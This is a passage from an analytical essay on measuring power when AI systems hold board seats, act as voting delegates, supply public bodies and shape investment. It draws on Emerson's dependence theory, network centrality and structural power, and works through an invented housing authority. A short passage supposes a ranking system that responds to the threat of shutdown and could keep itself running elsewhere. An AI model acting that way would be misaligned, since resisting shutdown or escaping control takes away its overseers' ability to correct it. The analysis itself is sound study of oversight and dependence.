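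The repeated runs also help distinguish real disagreement among the AI seats from random variation. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a supplier could make three copies look independent just by increasing it. The seats would then split more often, but they would split differently when the motion was rerun. If one seat really gives more weight to tenants' safety than the others do, it should dissent on the same motions each time. Random splits do raise a person's chance of casting the deciding vote, but a commissioner might not want influence that depends on chance.

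Buying the models for the three seats from different suppliers should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors when they came from different companies. The authority would have to run the same test on any mixed set of models it was considering.

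### AI systems with real board seats

The clearest real case is in Kazakhstan, where the state fund Samruk-Kazyna announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board. The fund owns most of the country's national companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as a digital independent member "with voting rights", built on a Kazakh language model and drawing on board decisions since 2008. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

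The board had seven members at the time, including the prime minister. If each member has one vote and four votes pass a decision, SKAI has one-seventh of the power on either index and a swing in 31% of cases, the same as the prime minister. The Central Asian news site Fergana News quotes media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko as saying that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never know what they contain.

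If he is right, the vote may really belong to whoever writes them. Suppose this is another board member, who then controls two of the seven votes. That member's chance of a swing doubles from 31% to 63% and everyone else's falls to 25%, although the board would still appear to have seven independent voters.

We can learn little about SKAI's influence from its voting record. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports the fund's digital director, Ablaikhan Ospanov, as saying in January 2026 that SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven questions each, and had voted "for" on practically all of them, as had the other members. That makes between 18 and 42 votes, nearly all of which would have gone the same way without SKAI's vote. A member with no influence who always voted with the expected majority, like Dahl's chameleon, would have the same record. SKAI also gives a written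 or spoken conclusion on each question, which may have persuaded some members, but to find out we would need to know what they thought before they received it.

The legality of the appointment is also doubtful. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about it and published the answer. The Russian state news agency TASS reports in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* that, according to the regulator, the law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to sit on a board, even at state-owned companies. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility.

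The fund seems to have kept SKAI on its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* still lists SKAI beside seven people, one of whom joined only in April 2026. The stock exchange's notice of that appointment, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), says the board has "eight people", which matches the fund's list only if SKAI is counted. So SKAI has one vote according to the fund, but none that counts in law if the regulator is right. The difference would matter if a decision passed by a single vote.

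Other appointments gave AI systems less than the headlines suggested. Fergana News lists several, including VITAL, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures put on its board in 2014, reportedly with a vote on investments. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later told Nikkei that VITAL was an observer, but that the board had agreed not to make an investment without its support. If the board kept to that agreement, VITAL had a veto. In Coleman's terms, a veto is full power to prevent, which is more than most directors have.

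| System | Body | Formal power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SKAI | Board of Samruk-Kazyna, since 2025 | One vote according to the fund, though the regulator says only people can be members |
| VITAL | Board of Deep Knowledge Ventures, 2014 | Reportedly a vote, later described as observer status with a veto by agreement |
| Alicia T. | Leadership of a data division at the Finnish company Tieto, 2016 | A place in management, with no seat on the company's board |
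| Aiden Insight | Board of International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Observer without a vote |
| Arya | Board of Realbotix, United States, 2024 | Adviser |

Online organisations have fewer legal obstacles. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members usually vote through software on a blockchain, with one vote for each token they own. They can delegate their votes to any account, including one that an AI system operates. The NEAR Foundation, which supports one such blockchain, said in 2025 that it was working on AI delegates that would learn members' preferences and vote for them. It hoped this would help with low turnout.

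An AI delegate's formal power is the number of tokens delegated to it, which the owners can normally take back. When turnout is low, this number understates the delegate's influence. If a delegate votes with 10% of all tokens and the other voters hold 15%, the delegate casts 40% of the votes. The right to withdraw a delegation also gives owners less control when they delegated in order to stop reading the proposals.

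If a thousand members each had a personal delegate built on the same model, the delegates could vote as a bloc, even if each held only a few tokens. Whether they do depends on how closely each delegate follows its owner's preferences. One can test this by giving a delegate the same proposal under two owners with opposite preferences. If it votes differently for each, the owners still control their votes. Otherwise, the model effectively controls the tokens of everyone who uses it.

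## Who depends on whom, and does a central position give power?

People could hold all seven seats on the invented housing board and still be unable to refuse their AI supplier. If the authority couldn't house anyone without the supplier's ranking system, and the supplier demanded a higher price, the commissioners would probably vote unanimously to pay it. A voting index would still assign them 100% of the power. Detecting this problem requires measuring dependence, which is how much one party needs what another controls, given the first party's alternatives.

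### Power as the other side's need

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on dependence. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to studies that rank a town's residents from most to least powerful. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" means little until we know over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. His central claim is that this power equals B's dependence on A:

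P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of switching. A builder depends heavily on a bank if the project matters a lot to the builder and no other bank will lend. A government that needs private investment is in a similar position. Emerson left later research to determine how wants and alternatives combine, so the equations show whether dependence rises or falls, but not by how much.

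There are two equations because each party usually depends on the other. The difference between the two powers is A's power advantage, and the average of the two dependences is the relation's cohesion. If two partners need each other badly and equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other and can get a lot from them.

Emerson's central claim is a premise rather than a finding, and it fits lasting relations, such as a supply contract, better than sudden threats. A robber with a gun has power over a passer-by who needed nothing from him a minute earlier. The victim now arguably depends on the robber to stay alive, but nobody could have predicted this from the victim's earlier wants and alternatives.

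Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This doesn't change the imbalance, so the weaker party is just as exposed to the next demand. If caseworkers come to share the priorities built into the ranking system, they will complain less, but the authority will need the supplier as much as before.

### Four ways to restore balance

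Emerson thought unbalanced relations were unstable, because a party that uses its advantage gives the other a reason to change the relation. Dependence has two ingredients and runs in two directions, which gives the weaker party four possible changes. For a builder (B) who needs a bank (A), they are:

- B wants the loan less, perhaps by giving up the project.
- B finds another lender.
- B makes the relation more valuable to A. Emerson calls this giving status, because prestige costs little to give and many people want it.
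- B cuts off A's alternatives by forming a coalition. If all the builders in town negotiate together, the bank can't replace one with another. Emerson's historical example is organised labour.

A new lender reduces the bank's power over the builder, while a coalition increases the builders' power over the bank. The theory doesn't predict which will happen, because that depends on what the circumstances allow.

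In discussing status, Emerson also asked why people value physicists more than plumbers. He suspected that it depends less on the importance of physics than on how hard physicists are to replace. If he was right, people who do essential work have little power over an organisation that can easily replace them with someone or something else.

### The centre of a network

The person or group at the centre of a network does not necessarily have the most power. Researchers measure centrality in several ways. Degree is the number of direct links a position has. Betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with positions that are themselves central. In a study of community power like Hunter's, a nomination would then count for more if it came from someone who had received many nominations (Bonacich and Lloyd, 2001).

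In 1983, Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi tested whether central positions bring power in bargaining. In their experiment, the main links connected five people in a line:

A – B – C – B – A

Two linked people could divide 24 points if they agreed on a split, and each person could make only one deal per round. Other links were worth only 8 points, and the centrality scores leave them out. C is the most central by betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and ties with the Bs on degree. But the Bs made the best deals. When a B dealt with an A, the B kept 15.43 points on average and the A got 8.57. When a B dealt with C, the B kept 13.97 and C got 10.03. In simulations of the same network, the Bs kept 17.94 points when dealing with an A and 16.96 when dealing with C. The centre's neighbours also made the best deals in simulated networks of 7, 10 and 13 people.

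This happens because every 24-point deal needs a B. There are only two Bs, so at least one of the other three people goes without one in every round. The As and C therefore have to offer the Bs good terms, while a B who dislikes an offer can turn to someone else. C is linked to two people, but both have other options.

The 1983 results came from negotiated deals with binding terms. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use such advantages less when they exchange favours without agreeing on terms, and its laboratory experiment partly supported this. The 1983 results are therefore a better guide to contracts than to cooperation between colleagues.

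### One formula with two signs

Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, proposed a measure that covers both the usual cases, in which central positions bring power, and the bargaining results:

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

R is a table with a 1 wherever two positions have a link and a 0 everywhere else. I is the identity matrix, the bold-looking 1 at the end is a column of ones, and α only sets the scale. β determines how much the neighbours' scores count, and in which direction. With α = 1, a position's score is its number of links plus β times the sum of its neighbours' scores. For the line of five, this gives three equations:

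A = 1 + βB

B = 2 + β(A + C)

C = 2 + 2βB

Solving them for two values of β gives the following scores, shown here with the simpler measures and the experimental results:

| Position | Degree | Pairs it lies between | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = −0.2 | Points kept per deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.68 | 8.57 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.95 | 1.59 | 13.97 or 15.43 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3.18 | 1.36 | 10.03 |

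With β = −0.2, B and C both start with 2 for their two links. B loses only 0.2 × (0.68 + 1.36) = 0.41 because its neighbours are weak, while C loses 0.2 × (1.59 + 1.59) = 0.64 because its neighbours are strong. On this line, C has the highest score whenever β is positive, and B does whenever β is negative. This holds as long as β stays between about −0.58 and 0.58, the range in which the effects of more distant links shrink towards zero.

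A positive β suits things that spread along links, such as information. If β is the chance that someone who hears news passes it on to any given contact, the score is the expected number of messages that a person's news sets off. A negative β suits bargaining in which a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, so links to people with no alternatives bring more power than links to people with many.

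Cook and colleagues expected A and C to be equally weak against the Bs, but C got better terms than A in the experiment and in all four simulations. Bonacich's measure also reflects this difference, since C's score on this line is always twice A's.

Bonacich's measure did worse on the seven-person network, where the centre has three neighbours and each neighbour has one further contact. The centre ranks first whatever β is, although its neighbours earned more. Bonacich got the right order only by counting the outermost links in one direction, which he admits was ad hoc, and only when β was about −0.4 or lower. The measure also ignores everything outside the network, including differences in the value of what people have to offer.

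In an exchange with Simon Rodan, published as *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, Bonacich argues that researchers should choose the sign of β based on the kind of relation they are studying. β can be positive even when the relation is competitive, as in college sports, where a team improves its ranking by playing highly ranked opponents. Rodan replies that in some networks the two signs give nearly identical scores, so the same data would seem to confirm both that powerful contacts help and that they harm. According to the software manual on RDocumentation, scores can also be unstable when the size of β changes, particularly if β is negative.

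An AI supplier can belong to two networks that need opposite signs of β. In one, its model's phrasing and judgements spread to the organisations that use it and from there to others, so β should be positive. In the other, suppliers compete for contracts, and β may need to be negative because an authority that chooses one supplier's ranking system usually rejects the others. A supplier whose model has spread widely may therefore still have to bargain hard for each contract.

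The comparison with the experiment is imperfect. Unless a supplier runs short of computing power, it can serve one customer without dropping another, so its customers don't have to outbid each other as the As and C do. The supplier's power over them comes mainly from how hard it is for them to leave.

### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI proposed to end the supply on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Cursor's access to the models had therefore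 depended partly on who owned Cursor.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, played down the effect of losing OpenAI's models, which he said served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He had a reason to minimise the loss, and share of traffic doesn't measure need. A customer can replace a supplier that serves half its traffic if another model does the same work equally well. But 5% could matter a lot if some developers pay for Cursor mainly to use OpenAI's models. The number of developers who leave after the shutoff would be better evidence of how much Cursor depends on OpenAI.

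Developers will still be able to use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. This avoids the effect of losing Cursor's contract but doesn't make anyone less dependent on OpenAI.

Cursor was already following Emerson's remedy of finding other sources. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX's AI division and Cursor were jointly training a model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, Anthropic also promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, where Anthropic's models already handled a large share of use. Cursor may therefore come to depend more on Anthropic, which sells a competing tool, Claude Code.

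Economists often measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared shares. Suppose a coding tool gets 50%, 45% and 5% of its model use from three suppliers. Its index is 0.25 + 0.2025 + 0.0025 = 0.455. If the smallest supplier leaves and the largest takes over its share, the index rises to 0.505. The maximum is 1, when there is only one supplier. The index doesn't measure how long it takes to switch suppliers, and it counts two suppliers as separate even if they resell the same model.

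OpenAI doesn't seem to have needed Cursor much either. The analyst firm IDC argues in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. If Truell's figure is a fair guide, neither company depended much on the other, and either could end the relation with little loss. In that case, OpenAI had little power over Cursor in Emerson's sense, because threatening a cutoff could not have won large concessions. A threat from a supplier that handled most of Cursor's traffic would be more serious.

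AI suppliers have cut off rivals before. The blog AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access. Anyone who tracks dependence on AI suppliers should therefore record whether a supplier and its customer compete, or might soon compete because of an acquisition.

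### When one party needs nothing

In Emerson's equations, the caseworkers' power over the authority's ranking system equals the system's dependence on them. The system has no use for money or praise, so its dependence is zero. By the equations, the caseworkers then have no power over it, even in an office where staff can rewrite the ranking criteria in an afternoon. The equations describe how one party gets another to give in, but staff don't have to bargain with software they can change themselves.

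The solution is to ask whose goals are involved. Chin and colleagues separate an entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to achieve them. On this approach, we should measure how much the supplier needs the authority's fees. A threat to cancel the contract may get the supplier to change the system, even if the system itself would not respond to threats.

Some AI systems may behave as if they had needs. Emerson's theory can cover this, because it counts rewards that an actor obtains unconsciously. The authority could test for this by submitting the same files with and without a note that bad rankings will lead to a shutdown. If the rankings change, people have some leverage over the system. They would lose that leverage if the system could keep itself running elsewhere.

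A system can also change how much people depend on each other, even if it needs nothing from them. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with, until a third child moves in and befriends one of them. The child with two friends now needs the old friend less, and slowly comes to dominate, even if nobody understands why. Similarly, when the authority's managers can get applications ranked by the system instead of the caseworkers, they have less reason to listen to the caseworkers. To detect this, the authority would have to measure how much its managers still need the caseworkers.

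### The housing authority and its one supplier

Suppose the authority pays its supplier $2 million a year, out of the supplier's total sales of $400 million. The supplier can cancel with 11 weeks' notice, about what Cursor got, but the authority would need 39 weeks to buy, install and test a replacement. That would leave it without a system for 28 weeks. If the backlog grew by 150 applications a week, as in the shutdown drill, it would reach 4,200. If staff had lost some of their skill and could rank only 100 applications a week by hand, the backlog would reach 8,400.

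These figures allow a rough estimate of each side's power. If a replacement costs $1.2 million to install and each delayed application costs $100 to clear, losing the supplier would cost the authority about $1.6 million, so it would save money by accepting any demand that costs less. If the supplier would lose $500,000 in profit from the rest of the contract, the authority could win concessions worth at most that much by threatening to leave. The supplier's power advantage is therefore about $1.1 million. This estimate leaves out the harm to families who wait longer and assumes that each side believes the other's threats.

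Each of Emerson's four changes would affect a different part of the estimate:

| Change | What the authority could do | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Want it less | Decide 100 applications a week by waiting time alone, which needs no ranking | Backlog after a cutoff falls from 4,200 to 1,400 |
| Find another source | Keep a second supplier's system tested and ready | Replacement takes 9 weeks, less than the notice period |
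| Make the relation more valuable to the supplier | Let the supplier advertise the authority as a model customer | Supplier's loss if the authority leaves rises from $500,000 to $800,000 |
| Form a coalition | Buy jointly with 59 authorities of the same size | The group provides 30% of the supplier's sales instead of 0.5% |

Keeping a second system ready looks like the best option, because it works without the first supplier's cooperation. But it costs money every year and helps only if the second system uses a different model. Joint buying would add more bargaining power, but could give 60 authorities the same blind spots. Becoming a showcase customer could backfire if the authority started hiding the system's faults to protect its own reputation. A year's notice would also be enough to install a replacement before the old system stopped.

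The authority should also stop buying its voting model and its ranking system from the same company. The supplier's model casts three of the seven votes on any motion to replace the supplier, so the motion fails if the model and just one commissioner vote against it.

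## How does a state's need for investment limit what it can decide?

A supplier that the housing authority can't do without may never have to threaten to leave. If officials know the harm a cutoff would do, they will avoid decisions that might cause one, and there will be no letter or phone call to show why. This is called structural power, which comes from others' need for an actor's routine contribution and doesn't require the actor to ask for anything. Most research on it concerns governments and private investors.

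### Companies that don't have to ask

In "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977), the sociologist Fred Block argued that governments would mostly avoid harming business even if business people had no common plan and no friends in office. Officials need tax revenue and want to stay in power, and both depend on jobs and growth, which depend on investment. If companies expect a policy to reduce profits, each decides on its own to invest less. People then lose their jobs and blame the government, so officials who foresee this drop the policy.

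In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom called the loss of investment an automatic punishment. Nobody has to intend it, because a manager who cancels a factory when its expected return falls is just doing the job.

Suppose a government taxes profits of 100 at 25% and collects 25. It raises the rate to 30%, companies invest less, and taxable profits fall to 80, so it now collects 24. At the new rate, the government loses revenue whenever profits fall by more than a sixth. A finance minister who expects such a fall will leave the rate at 25%, and the companies will have influenced tax policy without having to say anything about it.

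Lobbying, by contrast, requires somebody to hold a meeting, make a donation or write a letter, and a researcher can look for records of it. The two often work together, because a lobbyist's warning about lost jobs is more convincing to officials who already expect them.

The political economist Susan Strange used "structural power" more broadly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes her idea as the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act, and applies it to control over finance, cloud platforms, technical standards and supply chains. Herrera presents these claims as conceptual and hasn't tested them. A company that sets the standard for connecting AI systems to public records would have power in this sense even if no government needed its investment. The narrower sense, based on a government's need for investment, is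 easier to measure because one can ask what the government would lose without it.

### Which taxes deter investment?

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the argument with a formal model. They concluded that it is false for policies already in place, because with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

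An invented owner shows how this works. She has $100 of profit, which she can spend now or invest for a year at 10%.

An ordinary tax applies to all profits, including the return on her investment. At a 25% rate, she keeps $75 of a $100 profit. If she invests that for a year at 10%, she earns $7.50 and keeps $5.63 after tax, a gain of 7.5%. At a 50% rate, the gain is only 5%, so investing is less attractive.

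Now suppose the government exempts whatever she invests and taxes only the profit she takes out to spend. At 25%, she can spend $75 now, or invest the whole $100 and have $110 next year, which leaves $82.50 after tax. At 50%, she can spend $50 now or $55 next year. Waiting gains her 10% at either rate. If she keeps investing the same share of her profit, the government can double the tax rate and give the money to wage earners without reducing investment.

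The result changes if she expects the tax to rise:

| Tax | Spend now | Invest, then spend next year | Gain from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All profits, 25% | $75.00 | $80.63 | 7.5% |
| All profits, 50% | $50.00 | $52.50 | 5% |
| Spent profits only, 25% | $75.00 | $82.50 | 10% |
| Spent profits only, 50% | $50.00 | $55.00 | 10% |
| Spent profits only, 25% now and 50% next year | $75.00 | $55.00 | −27% |

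In the last row, she is better off taking her money out while the rate is still low. Once the 50% rate is in force and she expects it to last, the gain from waiting returns to 10%. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the state may still depend on capital in a dynamic sense, because a tax that is harmless once in force can reduce investment while people are expecting it.

Democracies can't easily skip that period, since candidates announce taxes in campaigns and legislatures debate them for months. A government could impose a tax by surprise, but owners might then expect more surprises. The invented owner also can't move abroad. If she could, and could spend her profits there untaxed, even the tax on spent profits would give her a reason to leave.

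### Banks, employers and Latin American taxes

*Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) describes how interest in structural power revived after the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers have measured this power mainly by finding places or periods in which governments needed investors to different degrees.

In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) examine how American employers' power changed over time. Before the 1930s, individual states made most social policy, and a company that disliked one state's taxes could expand in another. The Depression weakened this power, partly because the federal government took over much of social policy and companies can't leave the country as easily as they can leave a state. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, although many employers opposed it. Some employers later supported such programmes, but Hacker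 and Pierson warn against inferring that employers influenced a policy just because it matches what they want, since they may have adapted to laws they couldn't stop.

Culpepper and Reinke (2014) compared the 2008 bank rescues in Britain and the United States. Both governments wanted their large banks to accept public capital, including banks that didn't think they needed it. The American government succeeded. In Britain, HSBC refused, so the government could not carry out its plan to recapitalise the whole industry.

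Someone counting resources would probably have predicted the opposite, because the largest American banks were enormous and vital to the economy. But they expected to earn most of their future income in America, so they couldn't risk defying its regulators. HSBC, by contrast, earned most of its revenue outside Britain. The comparison supports Emerson's point that one must measure both sides' dependence. It also shows that a company can use structural power on purpose, since HSBC knew it could say no.

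Woll (2016) also found that lobbying could not explain why bank rescues differed between countries. Banks' failure to organise helped them, because it left governments with the burden of stabilising the economy. A register of lobbying meetings could therefore be nearly empty when the banks' power was greatest.

Tasha Fairfield, in *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (2015), studied individual tax reforms in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile. She considered business to have structural power over a tax if her interviews showed that officials expected the tax to reduce investment. She separately assessed the power business got from ties to political parties, seats in government and the ability to act together, and found that this power did much to keep taxes on Chilean companies low. Argentina's farmers had little power of either kind in 2008, but they defeated an increase in export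 taxes by blocking roads.

### Can structural power explain everything?

Critics can reasonably complain that structural power seems able to explain any result. If a government drops a tax, one can say investors had structural power, and if it passes the tax, one can say they had less than usual. Partly for reasons like this, researchers on social policy turned in the 1990s from studying business's power to studying what business wanted. In *Bringing Power Back In*, Paster argues that this shift led them to neglect power, and that the way to bring it back into the research is to study how it varies.

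That seems right, provided researchers measure dependence before they know the outcome. They can record what officials expect to lose, then compare it with what companies did in places that went ahead, which may be very different. If officials wrongly believe that a company will leave, the company has power over them until somebody tests the belief.

An experiment can also test the effect of expected investment. Suppose 200 housing commissioners from other cities read the invented authority's proposal to replace its AI supplier, and half of them also read that the supplier is considering building a data centre in the city. If 60% of those who read only the proposal vote to replace the supplier, and 30% of those who also read about the data centre do, the prospect of investment has an M of 0.30 over votes to keep the supplier, even though the supplier hasn't threatened anybody. If both groups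 voted alike, the claim that the supplier had structural power over this decision would look wrong.

### Texas pauses its data centres

In 2026, Texas tested how far planned AI investment limits what a government can do. The research firm GLJ estimated that the state accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott had welcomed the industry for a decade, but on 3 August he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) reports that the grid operator had requests at the time for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres. In September, Abbott also stopped their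 environmental permits.

The pause contradicts a simple version of Block's argument, which would predict that a state with this much investment at stake would avoid one. But structural power depends on what the state gets from the investment, and data centres provide few jobs once built. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at a large campus in Abilene, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. Kern (2026) gives both figures in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* and adds that much of the 474 gigawatts was never likely to arrive. Abbott also faced an election in November, and many voters blamed data centres for higher bills and strained water supplies.

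The pause also affected the industry less than it seemed to, because it didn't cover projects that generated their own power off the grid. The Houston Chronicle found that construction had continued during the permit freeze at six or more of the 14 projects it reviewed, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. We therefore can't conclude that Abbott was willing to lose much investment.

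Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passed stronger protections. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Abbott's office ended the permit freeze ten days after the election. The office said the grid operator had finished gathering information, although the findings weren't due until 10 December. One of the first permits went to a gas plant for a $24 billion SpaceX project.

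This reversal is consistent with structural power, since Abbott no longer needed the votes and the state still wanted the investment. It is also consistent with lobbying, or with Abbott returning to views he had held for years. Interviews like Fairfield's could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether officials had expected to lose projects if the freeze continued.

Developers then hurried to get permits before Hinojosa took office on 19 January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*. Hinojosa had said her moratorium would apply only to new permits, so companies that got one early would escape it. Przeworski and Wallerstein's model might lead one to expect investors to hold back instead, as they might before a tax on next year's profits, which also hits investments made today. A government can thus affect what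 investors do while they wait for a new rule by deciding whether to exempt projects that start early.

Investors can also leave some projects more easily than others. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, reports that Gordon Johnson of GLJ expected projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with no power or permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that the analysis firm Modo Energy counted about 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas, 4.6 gigawatts with permits, and 90 gigawatts that companies had only announced or studied. A company has more bargaining power before it builds than after, a shift that the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain in 1971. The shift may be smaller for data centres than for mines, because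 data centre owners have to decide every few years whether to buy new chips for the same site.

The bank Jefferies ranks states from Tier 1, the most welcoming to data centres, to Tier 5, the least. It said a Hinojosa win would move Texas from Tier 3 to Tier 4. Researchers could use such rankings to check whether states soften their policies after a downgrade. But a downgrade may not reduce investment much. Jefferies expected tighter rules to raise developers' costs more than they would reduce the number of projects, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*.

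Share prices are a noisier measure. Exame's *Por que o Texas virou epicentro do temor que derrubou as bolsas* (2026) attributes the Nasdaq's 5.5% fall two days after the election to fears of restrictions on data centres. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all risen the day after the vote, and the Democrats had also won control of Congress. Still, if officials in Washington come to believe that restricting AI will cause a market crash, AI investment could limit national policy much more than it limited Abbott.

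### When the state needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that states could come to depend less on their citizens. States have relied on citizens for work, taxes and military service, which gave governments reasons to fund schools and extend political rights. Governments also have to consider that soldiers and police can refuse orders. If AI systems do the work and the policing, and taxes on AI profits fund the state, governments lose these reasons to take account of what people want.

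Redistribution would protect people's incomes without restoring this influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government distributing AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over the people who depend on its payments.

Suppose the city that runs the invented housing authority attracts a large AI company, and its revenue changes as follows:

| | Now | In ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue from residents' wages and spending | $80 million | $60 million |
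| Revenue from the AI company | $5 million | $40 million |
| Other revenue | $15 million | $20 million |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of residents leave | 8% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if the company leaves | 5% | 33% |

The city is richer after ten years and may spend more on every resident. But it would now lose a smaller share of its revenue if residents left, and a much larger share if the company left. A record of total revenue would show only the improvement. The city should combine these figures with evidence on how officials respond, such as the experiment with commissioners.

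Oil states offer some evidence, though contested, of what happens when a government needs its citizens' taxes less. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Existing institutions may therefore survive a government's reduced need for taxes. In the Texas election, voters also restrained an industry through the ballot, which doesn't depend on their being useful to that industry. In both cases the state still needed people to staff its offices and police, so neither is strong evidence about full automation.

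### What would a weaker strike look like?

Workers have structural power because employers need them to turn up. Employers may raise pay or drop a bad plan just to keep staff. When workers strike, they use this need deliberately, as HSBC used its ability to refuse.

The number of strikes is a poor measure of this power. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted hundreds of large stoppages in a typical year before 1980 and about 30 in 2024, but most of the decline came long before modern AI. A low count can also mean that employers give in early because they expect to lose a strike.

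A better measure is how much work continues without the workers. When American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government kept at least half of commercial flights running with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined. It then dismissed more than 11,000 strikers.

At the invented authority, a strike by the 40 caseworkers would once have stopped decisions on all 400 weekly applications. Now managers could decide 360 by approving the ranking system's recommendations, so a week's strike would delay only 40 applications. By this measure, the caseworkers have lost 90% of their leverage, even if their contracts, pay and right to overrule the system haven't changed. The authority can find this out without a strike by comparing how many applications it decides in weeks when many caseworkers are ill or on training courses with how many it decides in other weeks.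 It should also check the quality of those decisions, because managers who approve everything may only be postponing the work until applicants appeal.

Some of the lost leverage may pass to other people. If five engineers keep the ranking system running, they could stop nearly all the work by walking out. People as a group lose leverage only to the extent that the authority can do without the engineers too.

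### AI companies and AI systems

A government can depend on an AI company's money, on the work of its systems, or on both. The invented city can measure the two separately by asking what it would lose if only one of them stopped. If the company left but the authority kept a working copy of the ranking system, the city would lose a third of its revenue and the rankings would continue. The backlog would grow if the system failed while the company stayed, but the city would keep the revenue.

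The remedies also differ, since the city would become less dependent on the company by attracting other employers and less dependent on the system by keeping enough trained caseworkers. Public ownership would remove the company's power to withhold investment, but officials still could not switch the system off if nobody else could do its work.

AI systems could also make the investment decisions. Block's argument would still apply, because it requires only that investment falls when expected returns fall. Researchers could test such a system by giving it the same list of sites with and without news of a planned tax. If it chooses the invented city in 60 of 100 runs without the news and in 20 of 100 with it, the tax announcement has an M of −0.40 over the investment. Officials who know this may drop the tax. If they do, and nobody at the company understands or reviews the system's criteria,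 the city will be changing its tax policy to suit priorities that no person chose.

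## How is political control over government agencies measured?

A city can only guess how an AI company it depends on will react to a tax, but it can give orders to its own housing authority. Political scientists study whether public bodies follow such orders by distinguishing the principal, who delegates a task, from the agent, who carries it out. A legislature is the principal of its agencies. At the hypothetical housing authority, the board is the principal and the AI supplier, with its ranking system, is the agent.

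Delegation is difficult because the agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) gives the example of a manager who knows which investments will pay off but favours bigger ones than headquarters would, because the manager wants to run a larger business. Headquarters wastes the manager's knowledge if it rejects the plans, but invests more than it should if it approves them all.

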